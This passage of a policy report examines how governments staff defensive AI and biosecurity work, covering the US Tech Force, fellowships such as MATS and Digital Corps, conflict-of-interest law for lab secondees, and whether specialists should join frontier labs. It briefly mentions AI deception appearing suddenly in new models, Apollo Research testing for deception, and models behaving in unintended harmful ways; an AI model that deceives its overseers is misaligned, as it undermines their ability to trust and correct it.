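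Money probably held some agencies back too. At the advertised pay, 500 fellows cost $75 million to $100 million a year in salaries alone, and LawAI notes that agencies must pay this from their own budgets. A Tech Force fellow therefore costs an agency about as much as any other employee on the same pay. CAISI's parent department, Commerce, takes part in the programme, but the centre would gain little from a list of good evaluators if it could not pay them.

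The Tech Force is also small compared with the departures that came before it. Nearly 20,000 federal technology workers left under the Trump administration, and even after new hires the government had about 16,700 fewer by June 2026, according to Federal News Network. The 500 fellows replace about 3% of that net loss.

### How many fellows work on security?

OPM has not published how many Tech Force fellows work on security. It first advertised jobs for software engineers, data scientists and product managers. It added a cybersecurity role in April 2026, which Kupor attributed to demand from agencies, but his June list of available candidates still had no separate cybersecurity group. According to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*, the White House said in November that the programme's engineers would "modernize and secure" government systems, without saying how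 many would do each.

Even the fellows in the cybersecurity role may not build AI tools. One example of their duties in the job notice is advising on how to plan and apply security controls. This is useful, since a badly configured agency network is easy to attack, but it is ordinary security work. The Defense Department is preparing its own version of the programme, called War Force, and officials there expect trouble recruiting people with the right clearances.

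The rest of the programme's listed work includes AI implementation, new applications, better data systems and online services. LawAI found that it focuses more on modernising old systems than on testing frontier models. It argues that OPM should explicitly add AI evaluation, partly because the work would attract strong candidates who can't get the same national security experience in a company. LawAI seems right about the appeal, but agencies choose the projects, so OPM would also need an agency willing to pay for evaluators.

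The US Digital Corps, which places early-career technologists in agencies for two years, gives a better idea of how a government fellowship divides its people between kinds of work. U.S. Digital Corps' *Agencies and Projects* describes nearly 60 past and present projects and labels about a quarter of them as cybersecurity. Six of the projects are at CISA, where fellows have worked on cloud security and assessments of agencies' defences. One is at NIST, on methods for measuring AI systems, and two are at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, on outbreak data and pathogen genomics. The NIST project is clearly defensive AI work. Most of the other projects at these three agencies are defensive, but their descriptions don't mention AI. If the Tech Force had the same share of security projects, about 125 of its 500 fellows would work on security, and far fewer on defensive AI.

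The Presidential Innovation Fellows programme, which takes more experienced people for a year, sends a larger share to the relevant agencies. Of the 17 fellows in the 2026 class, three went to CISA's cybersecurity division and two to NIST, according to FedScoop's *GSA announces a fresh cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows*. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs both this programme and the Digital Corps, has not said that any of the five will work on AI tools. One of the programme's example projects is implementing a law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks (GSA).

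CISA also tried a fellowship for outside experts. Its first two fellows, in 2023, were a security chief at the technology company Aquia and the head of threat intelligence at a bank that settles currency trades (ExecutiveGov's *CISA Names Chris Hughes, Michelle Hook as Cyber Innovation Fellows* (2023)). Experts give up little to take part because the work is part-time, but the scheme adds only a few hours of skilled labour each week.

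### When the candidates outnumber the jobs

Two older programmes show what can happen when one body selects people and another has to employ them.

The Presidential Management Fellows programme recruited graduates from many subjects until the Trump administration ended it in 2025. OPM chose the finalists, 825 of them in 2024, and agencies decided whom to hire. LawAI reports that, on average, half of the finalists in the programme's last ten years never got a federal post. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, and candidates faced long waits during which they could take other jobs. The Tech Force divides selection and hiring between OPM and agencies in much the same way, though OPM has not announced a similar fee.

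The Digital Corps avoided this problem by having GSA hire the fellows and lend them to agencies. GSA asked fellows and agencies what they wanted before matching them, so fellows had a job from the start. This is harder with 1,000 people than with 70. LawAI suggests a matching system like the one that assigns new doctors to American hospitals.

CyberCorps, a scholarship programme, has a harsher version of the same problem. The government pays cybersecurity students' tuition, and they must then work in public service. In late 2025 some students feared that they would have to repay six-figure sums because so few federal cyber jobs were open, and OPM planned to give them more time to find one (Starks 2025, *OPM plans to give CyberCorps members more time to find jobs*). The following June, Kupor listed 549 CyberCorps members as vetted and ready to hire, while CISA was trying to fill 329 posts.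 Many of those posts needed more experience than a new graduate has, but the government had already paid to train these people and could appoint them without a competitive hiring process.

NobleReach, which also helps to recruit for the Tech Force, drew 3,000 applicants for a recent cohort. The Digital Corps received more than 2,000 applications for its 2024 intake and selected 70 fellows (GSA). These figures suggest that early-career interest far exceeds the number of places. Neither count measures how many applicants had machine learning skills, although more than 40 of the 70 Digital Corps fellows were due to work on AI projects.

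### Fellowships that train researchers

Nonprofits and frontier labs run most of the fellowships aimed directly at AI safety research. MATS, a nonprofit programme in Berkeley, pairs new researchers with mentors from labs, universities and government institutes for about three months. For summer 2026, MATS planned for 120 fellows, each with a stipend of about $15,000 and about $12,000 of computing power. Over a year the stipend would come to roughly $65,000, close to an American postdoc's starting pay.

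Anthropic pays its own fellows much more. In late 2025 it offered $3,850 a week for four months of supervised research, plus a computing budget. That is a rate of about $200,000 a year, slightly more than the highest General Schedule salary in 2026. A fellow at Anthropic could earn more per week than almost any career evaluator at CAISI. The company has also offered fellowships in AI security, which give security engineers a way into the field.

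Lab fellowships depend on the company's priorities. In December 2023 OpenAI announced a one-year, $150,000 fellowship for graduate students as part of its Superalignment team's grant programme. Half the money was for living costs and half for research. The company dissolved the team in May 2024. A student who had planned a thesis around the team's agenda would have had good reason to prefer a funder with a longer commitment.

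The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American nonprofit, places people with expertise in AI or biotechnology in policy roles at federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks, and pays them itself. A host can therefore take a fellow even if it has no money for a salary, the problem that held back some Tech Force hiring. This model may also give the funder influence. In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon's main backer was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which had links to leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics worried that the fellows would favour the donor's view of AI risk.

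In July 2025 the British government announced a year-long fellowship with a similar purpose, placing AI specialists in its departments. Meta, which owns a frontier lab, funded it through a $1 million grant to the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI. In Brussels, the nonprofit Talos Network prepares Europeans for careers in AI policy. Most Talos fellows will write or analyse rules, so it may help the EU AI Office more with policy posts than with the technical posts it has struggled to fill.

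### Biosecurity

The best-known biosecurity fellowship, the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity programme, changes people's careers without paying them a salary. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has run it since 2012 and takes about 30 people a year from government, science, the armed forces, industry and other fields. They keep their jobs, attend workshops over the year and meet senior officials, and the centre covers their travel.

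The programme costs little, and fellows keep their pay and positions, so it avoids the pay gap almost entirely. But it does not teach machine learning, so a virologist who completes it still can't build a screening model. It is more likely to help a biologist who already works on pandemic preparedness find a policy post or a collaborator.

The shortage of people who know both biology and machine learning requires a different kind of fellowship, long enough to teach a second field and with enough computing power to practise it. A one-year place for a new biology graduate would cost perhaps $100,000, which covers the postdoctoral starting stipend of about $62,000 plus overheads and computing. Twenty places would cost $2 million, less than a tenth of Coefficient Giving's October 2026 grant to Epoch AI. Some fellows would leave for drug companies or labs afterwards, and the value of the scheme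 would depend on how many did.

### Where fellows go afterwards

A retention rate measures this. Its usual form is

retention rate = fellows still in the intended kind of work on a set date ÷ all fellows who started.

Each part of the formula can change the answer. A programme that counts only its graduates leaves out everyone who quit early. One that surveys fellows at graduation records their plans, not the jobs they go on to take. One that counts any government job as success includes people who have left security to work on tax systems.

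The Digital Corps publishes the most useful figures. Of the fellows who started in 2022, 97% completed two years, and 95% of those graduates planned to stay in the civil service (GSA), so about 92% of the starters both finished and planned to stay. In 2026, 87% of the 71 graduates, or about 62 people, were continuing in full-time government jobs, according to the corps's director (Kuang, 2026, *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort*). The rate among everyone who started with them is probably lower, because some fellows probably left early. Fortune (2026) reports that the Trump administration's cost-cutting team gutted the corps in 2025. If a fifth of the starters had left before graduating, 62 people would be about 70% of the original group.

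In a survey published in 2024 by MATS, a research fellowship, about 78% of the alumni who replied were doing alignment research, either in a job or independently, and about 1% were working on making AI more capable. People with good news may have been more likely to reply. The survey also counts safety researchers at Google DeepMind and UK AISI equally as successes, so it measures how many people stay in the field but provides little information about who employs them.

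| Programme | Length | Places | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Tech Force | Up to two years | 1,000 planned, about 500 filled | None before 2027 |
| US Digital Corps | Two years | 70 in 2024 | 87% of 2026 graduates stayed in government |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | One year | 17 in 2026 | Not published |
| Presidential Management Fellows | Two years | 825 finalists in 2024 | About half of finalists never got a federal post |
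| MATS | About three months | 120 planned for summer 2026 | About 78% of survey respondents in alignment research |
| Anthropic Fellows | Four months | Varies by cohort | More than 40% of the first cohort joined Anthropic |
| Johns Hopkins biosecurity fellowship | One year, part-time | About 30 a year | Fellows keep their existing jobs |

### Do fellowships feed the labs?

Critics of these programmes worry that public money and charitable donations pay to train people whom the frontier labs then hire. The evidence differs by programme.

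It does not fit the Digital Corps. If 62 of the 71 graduates stayed in government, at most nine left. Nextgov's *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (2026) says only that some were going to the private sector. Even if all nine had joined labs, the government would have kept nearly seven times as many.

The Tech Force carries a greater risk, because its partner companies have agreed to help fellows find private jobs. FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners* reports that a later group of partners will also "create paths for Tech Force alumni into the private sector". Kupor told a conference in June that the government should help people who want to move. His case is reasonable, because a promise of lifelong employment would be hard to believe after the cuts of 2025, and a two-year term may attract people who would never apply for a permanent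 post. If half of the 500 fellows left after two years, agencies would still have gained 1,000 person-years of work and kept 250 experienced staff.

But the timing would hurt defensive teams more than others. An evaluator or a security engineer in a critical plant may need a year to learn the systems, so an agency gets perhaps one fully productive year before the term ends. LawAI proposes letting alumni return to government within three years without competing for a post. A specialist could then spend two years at OpenAI and come back with newer skills. This would help agencies most if they also kept the person's security clearance current, since otherwise much of the delay in rehiring would remain.

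Anthropic's programme is the clearest case of a fellowship that supplies a lab with staff, as more than 40% of its first cohort went on to work there. That was partly the purpose, since an employer learns far more about a candidate from a four-month project than from an interview. Anthropic also funds the programme itself, so the complaint about public money doesn't apply. MATS is harder to judge. Donors fund it, and labs hire some of its alumni, but others have gone to METR and UK AISI or have helped found new safety groups such as Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Counting alumni by employer one, three and five years after they finish would settle much of the argument.

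### Would they have come anyway?

A fellowship can have a high retention rate even if it brings few people into defensive work. People who apply to the Digital Corps already want government jobs, and people who apply to MATS already care about AI safety. Suppose that 80% of a programme's fellows are doing defensive AI work three years later, but so are 60% of the applicants who narrowly missed a place. The programme then added 20 percentage points, so out of 120 fellows, about 96 are in the field but only 24 are there because of the fellowship. If only 10% of the applicants who narrowly missed a place were in the field, the programme would have added 84 people.

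Comparing applicants just above and just below the cut-off, as Miserocchi and colleagues did with conference papers, would work for fellowships too. A programme could also choose at random among applicants with nearly equal scores, then ask where each applicant works and whether the job involves building or testing protective tools.

Comparing fellows with near misses can't detect small effects in small programmes. With 70 people in each group, a retention rate of 87% against 77% could easily be chance, but 87% against 60% could not. Pooling several years of MATS or Digital Corps applicants would give a more reliable answer.

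The Presidential Management Fellows programme left data that could support a much larger study. OPM approved all of the programme's finalists, but for a decade only about half got federal jobs. Researchers could use government records to find how many of the rest later entered public service by another route. Agencies chose whom to hire, so the two groups differed somewhat, but OPM's assessment scores would help correct for that. The Tech Force is now producing a similar group, because many of the 911 people on its June lists will never receive an offer.

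## Can frontier labs lend their staff to government?

Frontier labs can legally lend staff to the US government, but few such loans are on public record. These loans, called secondments, appeal to agencies because a specialist with a right or expectation of return to her lab gives up much less than one who resigns. But she still has a financial interest in her employer, so conflict-of-interest law usually keeps her from working on its models, which she knows best, and possibly on its rivals' models too. Loans therefore suit work such as securing government networks better than testing frontier models.

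### Ways to lend a person

The legal forms differ mainly in who pays the employee. Under unpaid leave, the company stops her salary but keeps her as an employee. The agency appoints her for a fixed term, pays her a federal salary and directs her work. The US Tech Force plans to borrow experienced managers from its partner companies this way and recruits its younger engineers directly. The Defense Department's version of the programme starts engineers at $125,776 a year, according to Military Times' *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers* (2026).

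The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a federal agency borrow people from state and local governments, universities, federally funded research centres and some nonprofits. A loan lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it to four. The two organisations agree how to share the cost, and the person can stay on their employer's payroll. The Act excludes for-profit companies, so CAISI could borrow a machine learning professor or an analyst from RAND but not an engineer from OpenAI. A nonprofit such as METR would first need an agency to certify that it qualifies. People on these loans count as federal employees under conflict-of-interest law, so a professor who owns lab shares faces the same restrictions as a lab engineer would.

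A part-time adviser can serve as a special government employee and keep an outside salary. An Army Reserve officer can also keep a civilian salary, and the Army pays for the days served. The Defense Department runs an exchange programme for technologists in which companies keep paying the people they lend. FedScoop's *OPM wants to leverage talent exchanges that would place feds in industry* reports that members of both parties in Congress have proposed a similar scheme for NASA.

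The European Commission borrows "seconded national experts", mostly from national governments. Their home employers keep paying them, and the Commission adds an allowance. By exception, it can also borrow staff from universities and nonprofit research bodies, but not from ordinary companies. The EU AI Office could therefore borrow a tester from a German agency, but not from Google DeepMind.

| Form | Who pays | Who directs the work | What the person may keep |
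|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid leave | The agency | The agency | A job to return to and, usually, RSUs that go on vesting |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Both organisations, by agreement | The agency | Job, salary and benefits at the home institution |
| Part-time adviser (US) | The employer, the agency or both | The agency | Outside job, salary and shares |
| Army Reserve commission | The Army for days served, the employer for the rest | Army commanders | Civilian job, salary and shares |
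| Defense Department exchange | The company | The Defense Department | Job, salary and shares |
| EU seconded national expert | The home employer, plus a Commission allowance | The Commission | Job and salary at home |
| Industry 100 (UK) | The employer | The National Cyber Security Centre | Job, salary and shares |

### An engineer with unvested shares

Two American criminal laws matter most to someone on loan from a lab. Section 208 of the federal criminal code bans officials from working on matters that affect their own finances or those of an outside employer or an organisation that has agreed to employ them later. Section 209 bars anyone except the government from paying them for their government work. Violating either law can bring a fine or prison, and under section 209 the company that pays faces the same penalties.

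Suppose an engineer earns a salary of $422,000 at a large listed company that owns a frontier lab. Two years ago she received RSUs worth $2.4 million that vest evenly over four years, the same grant as in the earlier pay example. She holds $1.2 million of vested shares, and another $1.2 million has yet to vest. CAISI offers her a one-year post testing her employer's newest model, at the top federal salary of $197,200.

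| Her choice | Unvested shares lost | Salary lost over the year | Can she test her employer's model? | Can she test a rival's model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid leave while RSUs go on vesting | None | $224,800 | No | Doubtful |
| Resign but keep the vested shares | $1.2 million | $224,800 | No | Doubtful |
| Resign and sell the vested shares | $1.2 million | $224,800 | Not for a year, without special permission | Yes |

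A lab employee who owns company shares can't test her employer's model while on leave to work for the government, because she has a financial stake in the company, is still its employee and expects to go back. The right to return would disqualify her by itself. In the Office of Government Ethics' *Letter to an Agency Counsel dated August 17, 1979*, Wruble (1979) agreed with the Justice Department that a leave-of-absence agreement counts as an arrangement for future employment under section 208. Giving up the right to return would solve that problem, but she would then be resigning from the lab instead of going on loan.

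Testing a rival's model is a harder case, because Section 208 applies only if her work would have a direct and predictable effect on her employer's finances. A routine check of whether the model can write malware may have no such effect. A test that could delay the rival's release, or a published ranking of both companies' models, probably would. The US Food and Drug Administration checks whether its outside advisers own shares in the makers of competing drugs, so an ethics lawyer would have a precedent for keeping her off the work.

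Selling her vested shares removes only part of the conflict. She can't sell RSUs that have not vested, so she would have to give them up or persuade the company to speed up the vesting. If the company does that as a special favour after learning of the government job, ethics rules bar her from working on matters involving it for two years. Even if she cuts all financial ties, the rules normally keep a new official away from matters involving a recent employer for one year, which is the full length of her post. An official can grant exceptions, and small holdings are exempt, but the exemption for listed shares in a company under review has long been capped at $15,000, and her unvested shares are worth 80 times that.

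The main cost of resigning is the loss of unvested shares, which grows if the share price rises. If the shares tripled, as Anthropic's did between April and November 2026, she would have given up $3.6 million. Tax is a smaller problem, because employees who must sell shares to avoid a conflict of interest can get a certificate that postpones capital gains tax if they reinvest in government bonds or diversified funds.

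### What the Justice Department allows

Unpaid leave costs lab employees less than resigning only if their RSUs keep vesting, and until 2026 it was unclear whether section 209 allowed that. OPM saw the uncertainty as a serious obstacle to the Tech Force. Kupor (2026) wrote in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* that nearly anyone the government wanted from industry would have substantial deferred pay, and that "forfeiting it would be unworkable". OPM had asked the Justice Department to settle the question.

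The Office of Legal Counsel answered this question in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026), a Justice Department opinion dated 3 March. It considered an employee of a large listed company who received RSUs in December 2024 that vest quarterly over three years. In January 2026 he takes unpaid leave for a 12-month government post. A third of the grant would vest during that year.

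A payment breaks section 209 only if it is intentionally and directly linked to the government work. The Office found no such link here because the company had fixed the amount and the dates before anyone discussed a government job, and the shares would also have vested if he had taken medical or parental leave. It relied partly on a 2022 opinion about Stanford University, which let an academic keep a discounted mortgage while working for the government. The Office treated stock options that vest purely with time the same way as RSUs.

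This cuts what the engineer in the example gives up by serving from about $1.42 million in salary and shares to $224,800 in salary.

The opinion requires a company to offer leave for government work on the same terms as comparable leave, so giving free health insurance only to staff on government leave could be a problem. New share grants during the year are risky because they could look like pay for the government work, so the Office advised companies to nominate people only after making any discretionary grants. The Office did not consider start-ups or the more complicated pay packages of top executives. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private companies in March 2026, so the opinion gave their staff less certainty than it gave Google's or Meta's.

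The Office also assumed that Tech Force staff would stay out of any matter affecting their own company. The opinion therefore settles the question of outside pay under section 209 but not the conflict of interest under section 208. An engineer becomes cheaper to borrow but still cannot test her employer's model. If she had resigned and sold her shares, she could have tested a rival's model from the first day, so the arrangement that costs her the least money also leaves her the fewest models to evaluate.

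Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, doubts that recusal, or staying out of matters in which one has a personal interest, will be simple even for ordinary Tech Force work. He told Nextgov/FCW (*DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*, 2026) that someone who owns AI shares and advises the government on AI would have been "a no-go" in his time. Cynthia Brown, of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, asked why the government, having pushed out a workforce, was replacing it with people who might still owe something to a company.

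Their concern seems stronger for a frontier lab than for the company the Office imagined, which had a diversified business and earned only a small part of its revenue from the government contract. A poor result from CAISSI would hardly affect the share price of a company that mostly sells advertising, but it could lower that of a company that sells little except AI models. The Office also suggested that, as a precaution, a company with unusually close ties to an agency might refuse its staff leave to work there. Labs that give CAISSI early access to their models arguably have such ties, as does Scale AI, the centre's partner on the DualChem test, which has agreed to nominate staff for the Tech Force.

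### How many managers have arrived?

OPM wanted more than 100 managers from partner companies. Executive Gov's list of first partners did not include Anthropic. In May 2026 the programme's director, Kevin Hennecken, told FedScoop that at least 15 managers were in the pipeline and that the first would start the following week. The first manager had started at OPM by June. In November, when about 500 engineers had joined the programme, FedScoop reported no separate figure for managers.

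Only one manager is publicly confirmed, and OPM had not named the company that lent the person. More have probably arrived since June. But OPM mainly sets personnel policy, so the known placement does little for defensive AI work.

The small number suggests that RSUs were only one of the obstacles, since the Justice Department had cleared up the main legal doubt by March. Finding agencies that want a borrowed manager and completing the ethics review also take time. LawAI expects agencies to examine potential conflicts case by case as projects and holdings change, and thinks this problem matters most for senior managers, who have the most deferred pay. OPM had told the Justice Department to assume that a typical recruit would be young and on a standard pay package, but an OPM spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the opinion would probably serve mainly the managers.

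### The removal of Collin Burns

Collin Burns was a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic before the Commerce Department chose him in April 2026 to lead CAISI. He was out of the role within days and, as far as anyone has reported, had no arrangement to return to Anthropic.

Accounts differ on whether Burns had begun the job. *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (Slashdot, 2026) summarises a Washington Post report that he started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. One of the Post's anonymous sources said officials asked him to resign that afternoon. The sources also said officials worried about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. Some senior White House figures had not known about his selection in advance.

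The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet also using unnamed sources, reported that the department picked Chris Fall while Burns was still being onboarded. The only reason Mitchell (2026) quotes from the department, in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, is a wish to move in a different direction. According to a note at the end of the article, an earlier version described Burns as leaving the centre, which implied that he had already joined. The outlet repeated the onboarding account in July in *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (2026).

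Both accounts could be accurate, because a new federal employee can spend the first days on paperwork. Most other reports treat him as having held the post. MeriTalk describes him as a director who resigned, and the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says he was "hired and then fired within days". Whether he held the post matters for his legal status, but probably not much to the next lab researcher the government approaches.

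Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic shares and moved across the country for the job. He called the dismissal "a dumb but predictable own goal". No one has published the shares' value, but each $1 million of them at the price Anthropic staff received in April would have been worth about $3.2 million at the November listing.

Burns gave up his lab shares, as conflict-of-interest law encourages, but still faced political suspicion about his former employer. A specialist who saw this could reasonably prefer unpaid leave, because she could return to her lab if the White House changed its mind. The case therefore makes cutting all ties with a lab look riskier, although doing so would let an evaluator test the widest range of models.

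### Army reservists and British secondees

Detachment 201 is a US Army Reserve unit for technology executives. In June 2025 the Army swore in Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil (then OpenAI's chief product officer) and Bob McGrew (a former head of research at OpenAI). They became lieutenant colonels, a rank career officers usually reach after more than 15 years, and agreed to serve about 120 hours, or 15 working days, a year. They mainly advise the Army on technology and on recruiting technical people.

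*Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow* (Stan, 2026) reports that executives from Cloudflare and the investment firm Sutter Hill, along with a former Reddit executive, have since joined them. The ethics groups' concern is understandable, since Palantir is a large Army supplier and the Defense Department awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million three days after Weil's swearing-in. Officials must have negotiated that contract before he took the oath, so his commission can't be why OpenAI won it. The Army said it would keep the officers away from matters that could benefit their companies, but outsiders can't easily check this because the Army does not publish what advice each officer gives.

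Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has run a scheme called Industry 100 since 2017. Companies lend it security specialists part-time, from about a day a month to a day a week, and keep paying their salaries. The specialists need security clearance and work on problems the centre chooses. They share what they learn about threats with their employers, as far as secrecy rules allow.

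Industry 100 probably gets more useful labour from each person than Detachment 201. If 100 people each worked one day a week, they would provide as much labour as 20 full-time staff, but at one day a month they would provide only about five. Industry 100's secondees are mostly practitioners, while Detachment 201 recruits senior executives, who contribute more through their advice and contacts. Neither scheme appears to have published a list of tools that its members built, so this comparison is based on how the schemes work, not on measured results.

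The British centre also has an easier conflict of interest to manage. It advises companies on security but does not regulate them, so a secondee from a bank who helps write guidance on ransomware has little power to favour the bank. An officer who advises the Army on which kinds of technology to adopt may influence billions of dollars of spending. An evaluator at CAISI would be in a position closer to the Army officer's, since a test result can affect a product launch.

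### Evaluators inside the labs

Labs have recently begun to borrow staff from outside organizations. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six people from METR would have access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

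In mid-November OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, organisations that test AI models or study how they work internally. Each agreement has a set scope. The organisations publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements avoid much of the equity problem because METR's staff stay on its payroll, which no AI company funds. The evaluators also get access to unreleased models and internal data, which helps labs attract specialists. But METR already struggles to hire enough people, and an evaluator working inside Anthropic isn't available for other projects.

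METR has already shown that it can publish findings a lab may not welcome. On 5 November it reported that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also judged that Anthropic's own August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it said the evidence could help competitors. Outside readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement that the evidence supports its conclusion.

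METR has a weaker position than bank examiners, who are public officials with legal powers. It works inside Anthropic under an agreement that Anthropic could decline to renew. Examiners can also be captured by the banks they supervise. After the 2008 financial crisis, David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reviewed bank supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks.

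OPM would also like to lend federal workers to companies. At a June conference covered by FedScoop, Hennecken said that, to his knowledge, NASA staff who had visited firms such as Boeing stayed only a week or two, which he thought was too short to understand a company deeply. A CAISSI evaluator who spent six months at a lab would learn how it tests models before release. She might also want a job there, and section 208 would bar her from working on matters involving the lab once she began negotiating for one.

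### Would borrowed staff favour their employers?

Capture happens when an official comes to serve the interests of the industry she is supposed to oversee, and it doesn't require bribery. Someone who expects to return to a lab may avoid embarrassing it, and someone who has worked only at labs may share their assumptions about which risks are serious. Supporters of staff loans say governments can manage this danger through recusal, limits on access, and borrowing people from several companies.

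Recusal deals well with conflicts that involve one identifiable company. A Google engineer who helps the housing department secure its network can stay out of cloud contracts and still do most of her job. But there are so few frontier labs that an engineer at CAISI who recused herself from matters involving her own lab could lose a large part of her work. Recusal also does little about interests that all labs share, such as light regulation, because a borrowed engineer may affect them without working on any matter that names her company. In the case of Detachment 201, the public can't see whether officers follow the Army's rules.

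Limits on access work best when the host can divide up the work. The British centre can let a secondee help with ransomware guidance without showing her another company's secrets. That doesn't work for an evaluator who must read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to judge whether the model is dangerous. In Anthropic's agreement with METR, the limits that protect the company's secrets also restricted the evidence readers would most need to check METR's conclusion.

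Borrowing staff from several companies reduces any one company's influence, and the Tech Force has more than 30 partners. But if OpenAI's engineers tested Anthropic's models and Anthropic's engineers tested OpenAI's, each lab would have competitors looking at its unreleased products. Labs would probably share less with the government as a result. Engineers might also go easy on a rival's models because they expect their own to be tested next. OpenAI's decision to admit four outside organisations also adds variety, but with less risk, since none of them sells a competing frontier model.

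These replies are more convincing for defensive work whose results don't affect the lender. A lab engineer could help CISA search water companies' software for flaws, as long as someone else chose which lab's model to buy. For model evaluation, CAISI would do better to borrow university researchers without lab shares under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, or to hire lab specialists permanently after they sell their shares. Burns's removal makes it harder to persuade those specialists to take permanent jobs.

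## Does it matter if defensive work moves inside the labs?

If governments can neither match the labs' pay nor borrow many of their staff, more defensive work will probably happen inside the labs. That matters little for tools the labs can build well and want to sell, such as software that finds security flaws. It matters more for narrow tools with few paying customers. It matters most for tests of the labs' own models, because those tests are much less valuable when the tester isn't independent.

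### The case for working inside

The nonprofit 80,000 Hours gives the fullest career advice on the question in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, heavily revised in August 2024). It argues that safety researchers may do better work inside a lab because they have stronger models, more computing power and stronger colleagues there. Some protective jobs also exist mainly at the labs, such as writing the rules for releasing a new model or guarding its weights against theft.

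Ben Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, gave a more recent version of this view in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He called the labs some of the best places in the world to research alignment and AI control (limiting the harm a model can do even if it misbehaves). He also stressed that a safety idea helps little until someone works through the details and builds it into a product.

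Labs can do this for many users. A safeguard that Anthropic adds to Claude reaches all its customers, who paid the company about $35 billion in the year to September 2026, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's analysis of its prospectus. By contrast, IBBIS's free DNA screening software has no effect until a supplier installs it.

The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, added that bad behaviour such as deception can appear suddenly in a new generation of models, so people inside the labs may be the only ones who can catch it early. He thinks being inside a lab matters less for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because researchers still understand very little about the models anyone can download.

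Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the funder now called Coefficient Giving for Anthropic in late 2025, thinks the world is better off with Anthropic than without it, though he is less sure than he would like to be. One of his reasons is that a leading lab can set good practice for testing dangerous models. For example, according to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic published a safety policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind created similar ones within about a year.

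These advisers have ties to the labs. 80,000 Hours discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. But it advises readers to avoid most lab jobs, including sales and work on making models more capable, unless they strongly trust the company's leaders. Todd warned listeners to question their motives if they conclude the most useful job is at a famous, high-paying company.

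The labs' high pay is another argument for working inside them. Employers usually pay more for work they value more, so a specialist may be most useful where the salary is highest. 80,000 Hours takes the high salaries and fast hiring as evidence that a lack of talent holds the labs back.

Pay reflects what an employer's customers and investors will spend money on. That makes it a fair guide to the value of cyber defence, which companies buy, but a poor guide to the value of watching for new diseases, which hardly anyone except governments pays for.

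### The case for keeping people outside

A lab can end a defensive project when its priorities change. OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team. 80,000 Hours says that several senior safety staff left in 2024, reportedly because the team had not received it, and that OpenAI then dissolved the team. Nonprofits also drop projects when donors lose interest, but those donors are not competing to release new models.

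Anthropic is under the same commercial pressure. Mowshowitz concludes from its prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down in developing more powerful models unless the whole industry does. The company's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A defensive project that needs the same engineers and computing power would probably have to wait.

Lab employees also have trouble judging their employer impartially. Carlsmith acknowledges that his colleagues, salary and shares could distort his views, and he plans to arrange his finances so he can afford to leave. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, though he can write freely about other AI topics if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. The public therefore gets less independent comment from him on the subject he will know best.

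Some of Anthropic's leaders seem to share the concern about money. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) cites an Axios report that the company asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up AI for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate admitted he would not be happy. The question is sensible, but candidates have an obvious reason to give the answer the company wants.

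Labs can also keep unwelcome findings private, as the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic showed. US law forces some disclosure by requiring companies that sell shares to the public to describe their risks. According to Mint, Anthropic's prospectus lists 88, starting with the fact that its models have behaved in unintended and harmful ways. Mowshowitz still thinks the prospectus plays down the danger, and investors need different information from someone deciding whether a model could help make a weapon.

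If too many specialists join the labs, too few may be left outside to check them. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic may already employ too much of the AI safety community's talent, and that this could encourage groupthink and make people less willing to criticise the company. He joined anyway because he thought it was the best place to do his own work, helping to design Claude's character.

Some subjects may also get less attention. The essay *Don't just aim for frontier labs* argues that some specialists should work on harms that AI already causes, which it says the labs benefit from playing down. Technical researchers in Bo and colleagues' survey valued studies with human participants less than other researchers did. If staff and money move to technical teams at the labs, there could therefore be fewer studies of how chatbots affect people, although the labs have far more data on their users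 than any university does.

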